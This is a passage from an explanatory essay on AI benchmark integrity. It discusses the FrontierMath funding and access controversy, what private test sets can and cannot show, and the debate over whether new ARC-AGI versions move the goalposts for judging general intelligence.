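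Finally, a third party can keep the test questions private and run the tests itself, as Kaggle does for the ARC contest. This works well when contestants can hand over their models, but companies rarely hand over their best ones. The third party therefore usually has to send the questions to the companies and rely on their promise not to store or use the questions. It also needs funding, and AI companies are among the few organisations with a reason to provide it.

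### FrontierMath and the price of secrecy

FrontierMath shows how a test designed to be hard to game can still go wrong. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, and kept nearly all of them private. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%.

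On or around the same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a LessWrong user pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known about the support. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

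Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them. In Epoch AI's own tests in April 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the released model differed from the earlier one, used less computation, and was tested on a different selection of problems.

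Withholding some problems from a company allows a direct check on whether access to the others raised its score. In Tier 4, a later group of 50 extremely hard problems, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private ones, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. In Epoch AI's January 2026 test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Training on the accessible problems would normally produce the opposite pattern, though the withheld ones may have been easier. By September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. If that figure covers the same 48 problems, Astra missed about one, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too, which access to the other solutions can't explain.

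The check has the same gap as ARC's private tasks. A company that owns most of a benchmark knows its subjects, its style and the form of its answers. It can commission similar problems for training, or use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model, while keeping a promise not to train on the problems themselves. Either would also raise its scores on the hidden problems. Competitors without that access would be at a disadvantage, even if everyone behaved honestly.

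Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, which it could do because the benchmark was public. If a private benchmark had as many, outsiders would see only that progress had stalled. Custodians can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing retired items. They can also disclose who paid for the benchmark, who owns the items and who has seen them, without revealing the items themselves. Epoch AI's contract prohibited even that disclosure, so the mathematicians could not take OpenAI's role into account when they decided whether to contribute.

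### Does replacing a beaten test move the goalposts?

Each time AI systems beat an ARC benchmark, ARC Prize introduces a harder one. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027. Critics say this practice moves the goalposts, because if every success leads to a new test, no evidence could refute the claim that a system is "not yet AGI".

ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. As that gap shrinks, new tests are needed to measure it. The foundation has also said that passing a version doesn't prove AGI. Chollet gave the series an end point in December 2024, when he said that AGI will have arrived once it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

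The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 fits this defence. People could solve both, but systems that did well on the first scored under 5% on the second. Anyone who had treated ARC-AGI-1 as the final test would have announced AGI because of a skill that barely carried over to longer puzzles in the same format. The newer puzzles take people ten times as long to solve, which accounts for some of the drop, but it's hard to call an ability general when it fails on them.

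However, designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new version of a test will start near zero even if the remaining gap to human level is small. ARC-AGI-3's launch scores of under 1% therefore didn't mean that AI was less than 1% of the way to human level. A better measure of the gap is how hard such tasks are to find. Google is in effect collecting evidence on this. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that alongside the exam's launch, which Kelly and colleagues announced in November 2026, Google offered $50,000 in a three-week contest for tasks that the leading models still fail.

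ARC-AGI-4 will test the defence further. Faisal reports that it targets the "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do them in a few minutes, the new version will still meet the terms Chollet set in 2024. If they require a good scientist's originality, most people will fail too, and the critics will have a point, because the standard will have risen from what most people can do to what only a few can.

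Chollet's end point needs more detail too. A designer who fails to find a suitable task may simply not have looked hard enough, so it is unclear when finding one has become "impossible". ARC Prize could settle this by stating in advance how many designers will search, for how long, and what share of ordinary people must solve a task for it to count as easy. Both sides would then know beforehand what a failed search would mean.
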